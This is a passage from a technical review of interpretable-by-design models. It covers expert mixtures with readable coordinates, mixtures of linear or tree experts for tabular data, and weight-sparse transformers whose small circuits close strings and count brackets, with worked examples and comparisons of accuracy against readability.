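|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 274.2 million | 363.7 million |
| Multiplications per token | 133.2 million | 133.4 million | 137.8 million |
| Loss (average of two runs) | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.22 |
| Fit of own description, r | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.630 |
| Fit of borrowed description, q | 0.317 | 0.162 | 0.495 |
| Readability | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |

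The standard mixture was the most accurate model but the least readable on this measure. The losses correspond to perplexities of about 9.2 for the standard mixture, 11.2 for wide experts and 11.6 for the dense model. In an earlier test of smaller models, the standard mixture also had a lower loss than the dense model but much less readable coordinates.

The standard mixture's experts may still be readable. Each coordinate in that model is the sum of 38 experts' contributions, so there is little reason for it to have a meaning of its own. In the wide design, each coordinate belongs to one expert, so the test in effect scores the experts. A fairer comparison would label the standard mixture's 768 experts from the texts on which their outputs are largest, as Herbst and colleagues did in other models.

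The standard mixture came last even though its own descriptions had the best fit, at 0.630, because borrowed descriptions fitted almost as well. This was partly because more than half of the examples were code. Mankash and colleagues also replaced each model's coordinates with random combinations of them. This hardly changed the scores of the dense model and the standard mixture, but it reduced the wide model's score from 0.523 to 0.384, which is good evidence that the wide model's coordinates are special.

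Sparsity may explain part of the advantage. Only 38 of the wide model's 768 coordinates can be active at once, while all coordinates can be active in the other models. The features of an SAE with 38 active features, trained on the dense model's layer outputs, scored 0.489. The gap between this and the wide model's 0.523 is small enough to be chance. The wide design seems to be about as readable as an SAE, without the need to train a second network.

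#### Tracing one prediction

Mankash and colleagues labelled 14,562 of the final model's 14,592 coordinates before choosing an example to trace. Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicted "degrees" with probability 0.715. They picked a chain of four coordinates from the 722 active at the last token. The four are in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, and their labels all concern numbers or measurements. Removing any of the first three weakened the next coordinate in the chain more than removing most other active coordinates in the same layer did.

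Removing all four lowered the probability of "degrees" only to 0.670. The chain affects the prediction more than random sets of four do, but something outside it must explain most of the prediction.

The researchers could also move the concept to another prompt. After "A rectangle has four", the model's first choice was "sides". Adding seven strong coordinate values from the right-angle prompt, increased by half, made "degrees" the first choice, with a probability of about 10%. None of 500 random sets did this. But they chose the example and the strength after trying several, so the result is better evidence that this can work than that it usually does.

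#### What the separate coordinates cost

The wide model's advantage in loss over the dense model is small and appeared only after about 5.5 billion training tokens. The dense model also stores far fewer parameters. In an earlier ten-layer test, a dense model with as many total parameters as the wide one reached a lower loss, 2.828 against 2.961, after half as many tokens, but it needed about twice the computation per token.

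The wide design's loss was about 0.2 higher than the standard mixture's. Some of this gap may arise because the standard mixture has a third more parameters and does 3.3% more computation. The two standard runs also differed by 0.063 in training loss, more than the gap between the wide and dense models. With only two runs of each kind, the exact size of the wide design's disadvantage is uncertain.

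Speed was less of a problem. With custom software, the wide model processed text at 97.7% of the dense model's speed.

When the researchers widened the residual stream from 768 to 1,024 entries, the model fell much further behind the dense one, with a loss of 3.35 against 3.03 after 3 billion tokens. Adding layers worked better, so the final models are deep and narrow. The gap could become a serious obstacle to scaling up, because large language models have much wider residual streams, but the wide model was catching up when the test ended.

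### Comparing the prices

The four designs have different baselines, so the table shows what each comparison measured.

| Design | Largest model (total parameters unless noted) | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1 billion | Dense, 3.8 billion | 0.9 to 1.7 points lower on benchmarks |
| MoE-X | 555 million active | Standard mixture of the same size | About equal perplexity |
| Rank-1 experts | 85 million | Dense, same total parameters | Perplexity of 33.9 against 29.4 |
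| Wide experts | 274 million | Standard mixture, 364 million | Loss of 2.417 against 2.22 |

The most useful baseline is a standard mixture of experts, because a developer who wants an efficient model would normally build one. Compared with that baseline, MoE-X has the smallest measured loss of accuracy, but it also makes the smallest change. Its experts are still large, and a reader has to interpret their neurons one by one. Wide experts impose a stricter structure and lose more accuracy.

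All these models are small. Kimi K2 has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest Monet model, and the rank-1 models were trained on about 14 passes through a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Both the readability and the tradeoffs needed to achieve it may be different in a model large enough to be useful.

A developer's forum post, *Interpretable by Construction*, describes similar difficulties in a project that builds on Monet. The experiments produced groups of experts for code, biomedical text and academic citations, but all the models had under a billion parameters and trained for less than a day. The developer writes that readability by design is still a goal, "not a property I've demonstrated", and that knowing when an expert is active is different from knowing what it computes.

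A reply to the post points out that training for accuracy may just move superposition into combinations of experts. Suppose that expert 1 alone means "dog", expert 2 alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each expert would look readable in most of its examples, but a trace of a sentence about birds would list the experts for "dog" and "cat". The developer's models allow up to 12 experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. One proposed check is whether pairs of experts are active together more often, or in more distinct patterns, than their separate activity would predict.

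## Mixtures whose experts are simple, readable models

An expert path through a language model is a list of sub-networks that someone still has to interpret. The path could fully explain a prediction if every expert were a formula short enough to read and the rule for choosing experts were readable too. Researchers have built such mixtures mainly for tables and time series, where each input is a named quantity such as a number of customers. Most of these mixtures select experts once per prediction instead of once in every layer.

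### One prediction worked out in full

In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022), a router scores the experts for each input, and only the highest-scoring expert makes the prediction. In the fully readable version, the experts are linear formulas or shallow decision trees, and the router scores each expert with a separate linear formula, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

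One model published in full has two experts and predicts an electricity-use reading from three earlier ones, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Its router also uses e₁ and e₂, the two experts' squared errors at the previous step.

score 1 = −0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.9x₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score 2 = −0.03x₁ + 0.11x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

expert 1 = −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃

expert 2 = −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

Take an invented row of data with readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and past errors of 0.1 and 0.2. The router's scores are

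score 1 = −0.05 + 0.036 + 1.35 + 0.038 − 0.012 = 1.362

score 2 = −0.03 + 0.132 + 0.12 + 0.023 + 0.01 = 0.255

so expert 1 makes the prediction:

−0.049 − 0.348 + 1.755 = 1.358

The router selected expert 1 because x₃ was high, which added 1.35 to that expert's score and only 0.12 to the other's. The prediction also comes mostly from x₃. This explanation is faithful by construction because the model performs no other computation.

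Expert 2 would have predicted 1.338, so the choice hardly mattered. The weights on the past errors are odd, because a larger error by either expert makes the router more likely to choose that expert again. A reader can see from the formula that the router does this, but not why it would help.

### Accuracy on shop sales and other data

Ismail and colleagues' main test was predicting daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann shops from 30 columns of data, including promotions, school holidays and the number of customers. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which is in the same units as sales and gives extra weight to large errors.

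| Model | Router | Predictions made by readable experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | none | 100% | 1,499 |
| 20 linear formulas | linear | 100% | 1,299 |
| 20 soft decision trees | linear | 100% | 821 |
| 20 linear formulas | neural network | 100% | 671 |
| 20 soft decision trees | neural network | 100% | 548 |
| Soft decision trees and a neural network | neural network | 43% | 452 |
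| Neural network alone | none | 0% | 458 |

A soft decision tree gives each branch a probability instead of choosing one. With a linear router, the mixture of trees had nearly twice the neural network's error, and the mixture of linear formulas had nearly three times the network's error. Even the linear version is a lot to read, with 20 formulas of about 50 terms each in the router and 20 more of 30 terms each in the experts.

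The fully readable version did better on other data. Its error in predicting credit scores was 3.37, compared with 3.32 for a deep network and 4.34 for a single linear formula. It also had the lowest error in 16 of 27 forecasting tests, which covered electricity use, climate and the temperature of electrical transformers. But most of these tests suited simple models, since a single linear regression beat all four deep networks in 17 of the 18 transformer tests.

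Ismail and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict how the sales model's output would change if one input changed, and collected 77 answers. Participants were right 69% of the time when shown the linear expert's weights and 42% of the time when shown SHAP explanations of a neural network. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants trusted the expert's explanation more in 87% of cases and the SHAP explanation more in 6.5%.

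The instructions probably account for part of this gap, because they told participants that a positive number meant increasing the input would increase sales. That is true of a linear weight, but a SHAP value shows how far the input's current value moved the prediction up or down. A shop with few customers can have a negative SHAP value for customers even though more customers would raise its predicted sales. Participants also preferred the explanations from a model with almost three times the other's error, although both models were right on the examples shown.

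### Routing by named groups of features

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, limit what each expert can see instead of how it computes. A person first sorts the input features into named groups and gives each group its own expert. The output is

output = Σ Gᵢ(x) · fᵢ(features in group i)

where Gᵢ(x) is the gate weight of group i and fᵢ is its expert. The router sets the weight to zero for any group that falls below a threshold, so the explanation is a short list of groups and their weights.

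For news articles, the groups are the main subject headings that libraries use to classify books, and a language model assigns each word to a heading. In an article about a meteor shower, the words "stars", "meteor" and "SPACE" went to the expert for pure science, which got half the weight. The model correctly classified the article as science and technology. The experts for text are opaque language models, so the path shows which words the model used but not how it used them.

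The table compares group routing with an opaque model of the same basic type. The scores are percentages of correct answers. For the courses, where fewer than 30% of students passed, each score is the average of the accuracy on students who passed and the accuracy on those who failed.

| Task | Groups | Opaque model | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes four online courses | Study habits, such as effort and regularity | 76.7 | 77.6 |
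| Diagnosing breast cancer | Three sets of ten cell measurements | 89.7 | 94.9 |
| Sorting news by topic | Library subject headings | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences | Library subject headings | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| Synthetic data | Clusters in the data | 86.7 | 89.5 |

Swamy and colleagues trained each model three times, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The gain on breast cancer is larger, but the opaque baseline was weak. In a later paper, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, used only ten features and reached 94% on data for the same diagnosis.

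The choice of groups affects accuracy. In a course called Geo, group routing scored 69.6 with groups based on ten earlier research papers and 81.6 with groups based on study habits, while the opaque model scored 73.0. The choice can also change the explanation. *Understanding Structured Health Data through Interaction-Aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model that predicts rigidity after a stroke from several versions of the same health record. Similar patients got similar expert weights, but the weights differed systematically depending on how the versions were constructed. The gain in accuracy was limited.

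Swamy and colleagues showed 56 teachers predictions for four students, with explanations from four models. The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness. Group routing scored 3.41 overall, about the same as an earlier self-explaining network at 3.38. The teachers rated group routing highest for conciseness and lowest for completeness. A simpler version of InterpretCC, which selects individual features instead of groups, had the best overall score, 3.78. The study measured teachers' opinions and did not test whether the explanations helped them predict the model's behaviour or help a student.

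### Newer routing rules and experts

*Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) replaces the router's scores with distance. Each expert is a linear formula that applies within a certain radius of a reference case, and another formula covers everything outside. An insurer could use typical customers as the reference cases, then explain the choice of formula by a new customer's resemblance to one of them. Where two regions overlap and their formulas disagree, the method leaves the decision to the user.

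On eight real regression tasks, they compared this method with an opaque Gaussian support vector model, using R², the share of the variation that a model explains. Both scored about 0.66 on car fuel consumption, but the opaque model scored clearly higher on laser data (0.91 against 0.77 at best) and stock prices (0.85 against 0.75). On the real classification tasks, they compared their method only with another mixture of linear experts.

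A mixture can also combine different kinds of readable model. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) combines a shallow decision tree, a linear classifier and a quadratic classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, using a linear router. On eight real tabular datasets, the mixture was usually within about two percentage points of a random forest. It fell further behind on wine varieties (94% against 99%) and sonar signals (73% against 80%), but was well ahead on census data (85% against 79%). Whenever one expert handled more than 90% of the cases, the researchers also trained that expert alone and reported the better result. The linear classifier passed that threshold on the census data, so the 85% may belong to a single linear model.

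Knowing which expert has the most weight doesn't fully explain this model's prediction either, because the prediction is a weighted average of all three experts. Suppose the tree has a weight of 0.6 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, while the quadratic expert has a weight of 0.4 and gives it 0.1. The average is 0.37, so the model predicts "no" even though the expert with the most weight favours "yes". The quadratic expert is also hard to read when there are many features. It handled about two thirds of the sonar cases, which have 60 features, and it needs 1,830 numbers per class just to describe how those features vary together.

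Readable experts can work with images if another network first translates the image into named concepts. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) train a network to detect concepts such as "gray" or "paws", and a selector to choose a formula that uses them. One formula for "squirrel" adds 4.5 points for gray and subtracts 8.4 for black. In a test with pictures of a pendulum, their method found the exact form of the rule behind the data, 8 sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. The network that detects the concepts is still opaque.

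### The opaque-router objection

If the router is an opaque network, nobody can say why it chose a particular expert, even if the expert itself is readable. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their own selector has this limitation.

Most of a mixture's predictive power may also come from its router. If 20 experts each predicted a fixed sales figure, such as 5,000 or 6,000, every expert would be readable, but the router would determine the whole prediction by choosing among them. Real mixtures are less extreme, but replacing the linear router with a neural network in the Rossmann test cut the error of the linear experts from 1,299 to 671. Much of that model's accuracy therefore depends on the router's choices, which the experts' formulas don't explain.

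De Santis and colleagues' results on animal pictures show this even more clearly. With only nine of the usual 85 concepts, one linear formula per animal identified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. Adding a second set of formulas, and an opaque selector to choose between the sets, raised this to 97.3%, close to an opaque model's 97.6%. A neural network using the same nine concepts reached only 74.5%, so missing information in the concepts, rather than the simplicity of the formulas, limited accuracy. The selector could get that information from the full picture, so most of the gain came from the selector.

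Group routing has a similar gap. Swamy and colleagues say their models support explanations in which a prediction follows "because and only because" of the chosen groups. But *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that presents the same design, states that the router takes all the features as input. A student's forum posts could lead the router to use only the expert on regularity, and the explanation would mention regularity but not the posts.

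A readable router avoids this problem, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the data. It made little difference in Ismail and colleagues' forecasting tests but nearly doubled the linear experts' error on shop sales. Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. *Fuzzy-MoE* (2026), which routes time series with if-then rules, describes the usual linear router as essentially a black box, while Ismail and colleagues treat a linear router as interpretable. A linear router's readability depends heavily on its inputs, since a person can understand a weight on "number of customers" but not one on entry 1,207 of a residual stream.

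### Opaque help with difficult cases

Some mixtures stay accurate by sending difficult cases to an opaque model. In the Rossmann test, the version that matched the neural network's accuracy used readable trees for 43% of predictions and a neural network for the rest. On the cases assigned to the trees, a single tree had an error of 92 and the neural network 121, so using a readable model there did not reduce accuracy. On the other cases, the tree's error was 1,292 and the network's 570.

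*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea with a series of small decision trees that pass a case to an opaque model when it would help most. The people affected at least know whether a readable rule decided their case, but the difficult cases, which may be the ones they most want explained, get no explanation. How many cases go to the opaque model depends on the task. On credit scores, Ismail and colleagues' mixture slightly outperformed a deep network while sending it only 0.2% of the cases.

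### Why this is hard to extend to language models

All these tasks are much smaller than predicting text. The news model sorts articles averaging 35 words into four topics, while a language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Ismail and colleagues left text and images to future work.

Schug's one-neuron experts already use linear formulas inside a language model, but their inputs are unnamed entries of the residual stream, and the router selects new experts in every layer. Swamy and colleagues' model selects experts only once per prediction, because they consider selecting them separately in each layer much harder to interpret.

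## Training transformers with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues tried to give the entries of the residual stream clearer meanings by training language models in which each neuron connects to only a few of them. If a concept were spread over 50 entries, every neuron that used it would need 50 connections. A model with few connections should therefore tend to keep each concept in one place. They released their paper in November 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

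### The training method

The models closely follow the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and read up to 256 tokens at a time, with a residual stream of 2,048 entries, which the researchers call channels. The researchers trained them on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, with 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code and 25 billion of more typical code.

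Training starts from a dense model and makes it sparser as it learns:

1. Do an ordinary training step, which adjusts every weight slightly, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Repeat these two steps, steadily lowering the fraction over the first half of training. In the sparsest models it ends at about 1 weight in 1,000.
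4. Continue at that fraction until training ends.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.50, −0.03, 0 and 0, and only two can be nonzero after each training step. A step changes them to 0.49, −0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The two largest are now 0.49 and 0.04, so the third connection replaces the second. The model can therefore keep changing which connections it has while it learns their weights.

At several places in each layer, a top-k step keeps only the largest quarter of the models' activations by absolute value, making them mildly sparse. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between accuracy and readability, but too much worsened it.

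One part of the model stays dense. It is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it adds a fixed score for each possible next token based only on the current one. The sparse weights therefore don't need to encode which tokens often follow each other. The table is easy to interpret but large. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. This is more than the published count of nonzero weights for the sparsest models, so the published counts apparently leave the table out.

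### How this differs from pruning a finished model

Pruning, which means training a dense network and then deleting its least important weights, takes much less compute than training with most weights at zero. Zhang (2026) tested whether pruning also makes decisions easier to trace in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still decide whether a picture belonged to a given class.

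These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original dense model and slightly more, 15.6% to 15.9%, in the pruned models. The circuits in the pruned models had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights lets a model organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation already organised for a dense network.

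This explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang studied image models with at most 90% of their weights at zero, while Gao and colleagues studied language models with up to 99.9%. A fair test would train the same image model with sparse weights from the start. Zhang also describes a third option. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote an already trained language model's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits. This method creates new units instead of keeping the old ones as pruning does.

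### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

To measure how easy a model is to trace, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. In each, the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. Six of them are:

| Situation | Possible continuations |
|---|---|
| Closing a string | Single or double quotation mark |
| Closing a list | "]" for a flat list or "]]" for a nested one |
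| Using a variable defined earlier | ".add" if it is a set, "+=" if it is a string |
| After "while True" or "return True" | Colon or new line |
| Opening a file with a telling name | "r" to read or "w" to write |
| Starting a loop over one or two variables | "range" or "enumerate" |

The prompts come in pairs. In the string task, the two prompts differ only in the quotation mark that opens the string.

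For each task, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges (the nonzero weights connecting them).

### How the researchers find a circuit

The search is also a kind of pruning, but it removes nodes instead of weights and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

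1. Give every node a switch, which has the same setting for every token and every prompt. When a switch is off, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training text.
2. Control each switch with a number between −1 and 1. The switch is on if the number is above zero.
3. Train these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible, where c sets how much each extra node counts:

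   task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on)

4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

Training normally follows slopes, but a switch has no slope to follow because it jumps straight from off to on. The researchers therefore substitute the slope of a smooth curve. This gives only an approximate direction for each adjustment, but it produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated influence on the task.

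The search is sensitive to its settings, so Gao and colleagues tuned them by running it 256 times for each combination of model and task. Pruned models are also often badly over- or underconfident, so the researchers rescaled each one's final scores, although they weren't sure that this is justified. Later work has raised serious doubts about whether the resulting circuits show what the full model does.

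### Circuits about 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. They varied the task loss that a circuit had to reach and averaged the circuit sizes over the tasks. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Size here means the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If 50 neurons in a dense model all read from the same 50 channels, they have 2,500 edges. If only 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero and those weights were placed at random, the same neurons and channels would have two or three. A circuit can therefore have far fewer edges without having fewer nodes, so the 16-fold difference doesn't show how many fewer nodes there are to interpret. Fewer edges still give a reader fewer connections to follow, and it is a real finding that such sparsely connected circuits can do the tasks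 at all.

In an independent replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and tested them on three tasks. In two of the tasks, one of which was choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. In the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The advantage therefore isn't just a result of counting edges, but it may depend on the task.

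### Closing a string

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest one closes a string with the correct quotation mark.

It relies on one attention head. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position so far to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

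The circuit works in four steps:

1. The token that opens the string sets two residual channels, one for single quotation marks and one for double.
2. In the first feed-forward layer, two neurons combine these into two new channels. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it shows that there is one. Channel 460 is positive for double and negative for single, so it shows the type.
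3. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends mostly to the opening quotation mark and copies its type.
4. The head writes the result to channel 83. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Suppose the query is 6, the opening quotation mark has a key of 1 and a value of +1 if it is double or −1 if it is single, and 20 other tokens have keys and values of 0. The opening mark gets a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) = 403 / 423 = 0.95, so the head outputs +0.95 or −0.95. With 200 other tokens, the output would shrink to 0.67 in magnitude, but its sign would still correctly show whether the mark is double or single.

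These steps account for all 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first layer reads two channels, uses two neurons and writes to two channels, which makes six nodes. The attention head reads those two channels, has a query, a key and a value, and writes to one channel, which makes six more. Six of the edges connect the neurons to their four channels. The other three lead into the key, into the value and out of the head. The query has no edge because it is treated as a constant.

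To check this simplification, Gao and colleagues fixed the query at one value throughout the training text. This raised the model's loss about a sixth as much as setting the query to zero did, so the query is nearly, but not completely, constant.

They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing outside the task. On ordinary training text, the output to channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this node as a clear example, and some of the circuit's other nodes were less consistent.

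The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few other edges, Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find this circuit just by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". The model has to know whether the list is inside another list, and it estimates this with an average:

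1. Each opening bracket sets three residual channels, which together act as a bracket detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it gives every token about the same weight. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket detector over all the tokens so far, which it writes to channel 1249.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. A built-in constant absorbs the head's attention unless the average is high enough. If it is, the head produces an output that makes "]]" more likely.

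If the detector is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, the signal is

signal = opening brackets / tokens so far

In a text of 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10. A cutoff of 0.07 would separate the two.

#### Predicting the model's mistakes

This method of counting has two weaknesses, and Gao and colleagues used them to predict when the full, unpruned model would fail. First, a stray bracket earlier in the text also raises the average. In the example, adding a five-token comment with one unmatched bracket would give a flat list a signal of 2/25 = 0.08, above the cutoff. When the researchers put the comment "Don't get distracted: [" before a flat list, the model did close the list with "]]".

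The second weakness is that a long list dilutes the signal. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives a signal of only 0.05, the same as the flat list of 20 tokens. The researchers tested nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, channel 1249 weakened and the model became less likely to choose "]]", until it chose "]" instead. The string circuit doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the sign of its signal, not its strength.

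These tests are some of the best evidence that a circuit can help people understand a model. The researchers predicted the failures from the circuit, then found them in the full model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the failure alone doesn't identify the mechanism. Those models may count brackets in a similar way. The match between the errors and channel 1249 is more specific evidence of how the sparse model counts.

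#### What the simple description leaves out

The simplified circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They judged some of these parts redundant, removed them by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate.

Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, mostly amplifying what layer 2 has written there. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's output raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while setting the contribution to zero raised it by 0.004, so the replacement captures most but not all of what layer 3 does. Gao and colleagues warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

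### Tracking the type of a variable

The researchers understand the third circuit only in part. A variable called "current" starts as either an empty set or an empty string. Many lines later, the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Two attention heads seem to work together:

1. Where the code defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token that gives its type.
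2. Where the code uses the variable again, a head in layer 6 searches for a token carrying that name, finds the one from step 1 and copies its type.

The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels. These seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues don't explain what each channel contributes, and they think the circuit would be hard to understand without examples of the task. OpenAI describes such accounts as partial explanations that still help predict the model's behaviour.

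### How separate the circuits are

The number of outside connections shows how far a reader can treat a circuit as a self-contained mechanism.

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

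An edge between a circuit and the rest of the network may not matter for the task, since the circuit's neurons can also do other things. But someone who didn't know the task in advance would have to consider all of these edges. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, so the other 17 tasks are probably harder to explain.

### Reading single weights

Another way to test a weight-sparse model is to ask what each remaining weight is for, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for weights in the feed-forward layers:

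1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short programs, each of which tries to identify those tokens, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a program says it matters. This should undo at least 75% of the damage.
4. Restore it only everywhere else. This should undo no more than 25%.
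5. Choose the best program and repeat steps 3 and 4 on ten samples of new text.

Programs that marked more than half of all tokens didn't count, because a description that broad is uninformative. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had a description that reliably passed when tested on new text. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model that Drori had trained on stories, 1.5% for a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model.

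Some of the difference arises because each weight matters more in a sparse model. Removing one weight from a dense model hardly changes its predictions, so there is little to describe. But sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of those in the sparse models had a reliable description.

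Descriptions of individual weights can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the programs could only check for particular tokens and their close neighbours. They couldn't easily express a condition such as "inside an open string", which the string circuit depends on. The method also shows when a weight matters but not what it does. Changing the language model that writes the programs shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points in a less strict version of the test, although the sparse models always scored higher.

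### Trading accuracy for smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights and between roughly 10 million and 1 billion total parameters. For each, they compared the pretraining loss, as a measure of capability, with the average number of edges in the circuits for the 20 tasks. The results depended on what they held fixed:

| Held fixed | Changed | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
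|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Fewer nonzero weights | Higher | Smaller |
| Nonzero weights | Wider model | Lower | Smaller |

Making a model of fixed size sparser therefore makes it easier to read but less accurate. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both readability and accuracy. A wider model can do anything the narrower one can, and it has more freedom in where to place its connections. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 bits per weight when there are 10 million possible positions and about 11.4 when there are 1 billion, so the positions alone can store more than twice as much information. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, because the same number of weights is spread over more neurons.

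This is encouraging because it means a model can sometimes be made more readable without becoming less capable. But the circuits in this comparison were still large, averaging from several hundred to several thousand edges. The string circuit had only 9, but it was an unusually simple case and the researchers had also cleaned it up by hand. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

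Gao and colleagues also measured readability by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and testing how well the circuit still did its task. A node that works as an on-off signal is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. The measurements were noisy, but wider models tended to do better on this test, as they did on circuit size. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. This may be because a model with very few connections has to store more information in the strength of each signal, as channel 1249 does when it counts brackets.

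### Larger and newer models

Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The 2026 version of their paper gives the same limit, and Barez and colleagues still described getting past it as a challenge in November 2026. The least sparse models in the main comparison have 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Kimi K2 has about 2,000 times as many active parameters.

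Total parameter count is less of a limit, since most of the parameters are zero. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the released version of the model with the bracket and variable circuits, has about 0.4 billion parameters in total. But finding out whether researchers can overcome the limit takes a lot of compute, because such models need more of it than dense ones.

The weight-sparse models from 2026 are still small. Drori's have residual streams of up to 3,072 entries but learned only from simple stories. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same training method at five levels of sparsity, but only on a narrow family of tasks that small models can learn. Its main comparison uses a model with only 75% of its weights at zero. These studies test the method more carefully, but they don't extend it to more capable models. Marin-Llobet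 and Heimersheim suggest repeating their test on larger sparse models that can reason in several steps, to see whether readable weights come from sparse training itself or only appear in models this small.

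## Whether the extracted circuits show what the model really does

Gao and colleagues searched for circuits with low task loss and few nodes. A circuit might meet both criteria by doing the task on its own with a method the full model never uses, and someone who traced a decision through it would get a clear but wrong explanation.

### Keeping or removing the circuit

There are two basic tests. In the sufficiency test, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the task still works. In the necessity test, they ablate only the circuit and see whether the task fails. Arora and colleagues turn both into scores, which amount to

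score = (m(what remains) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m measures performance and "nothing" is the model with every node ablated. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, and the fully ablated model gives it 0.50. If the circuit alone gives 0.86, it keeps 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% of the performance. If the model without the circuit gives 0.54, the rest of the network keeps 10%. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

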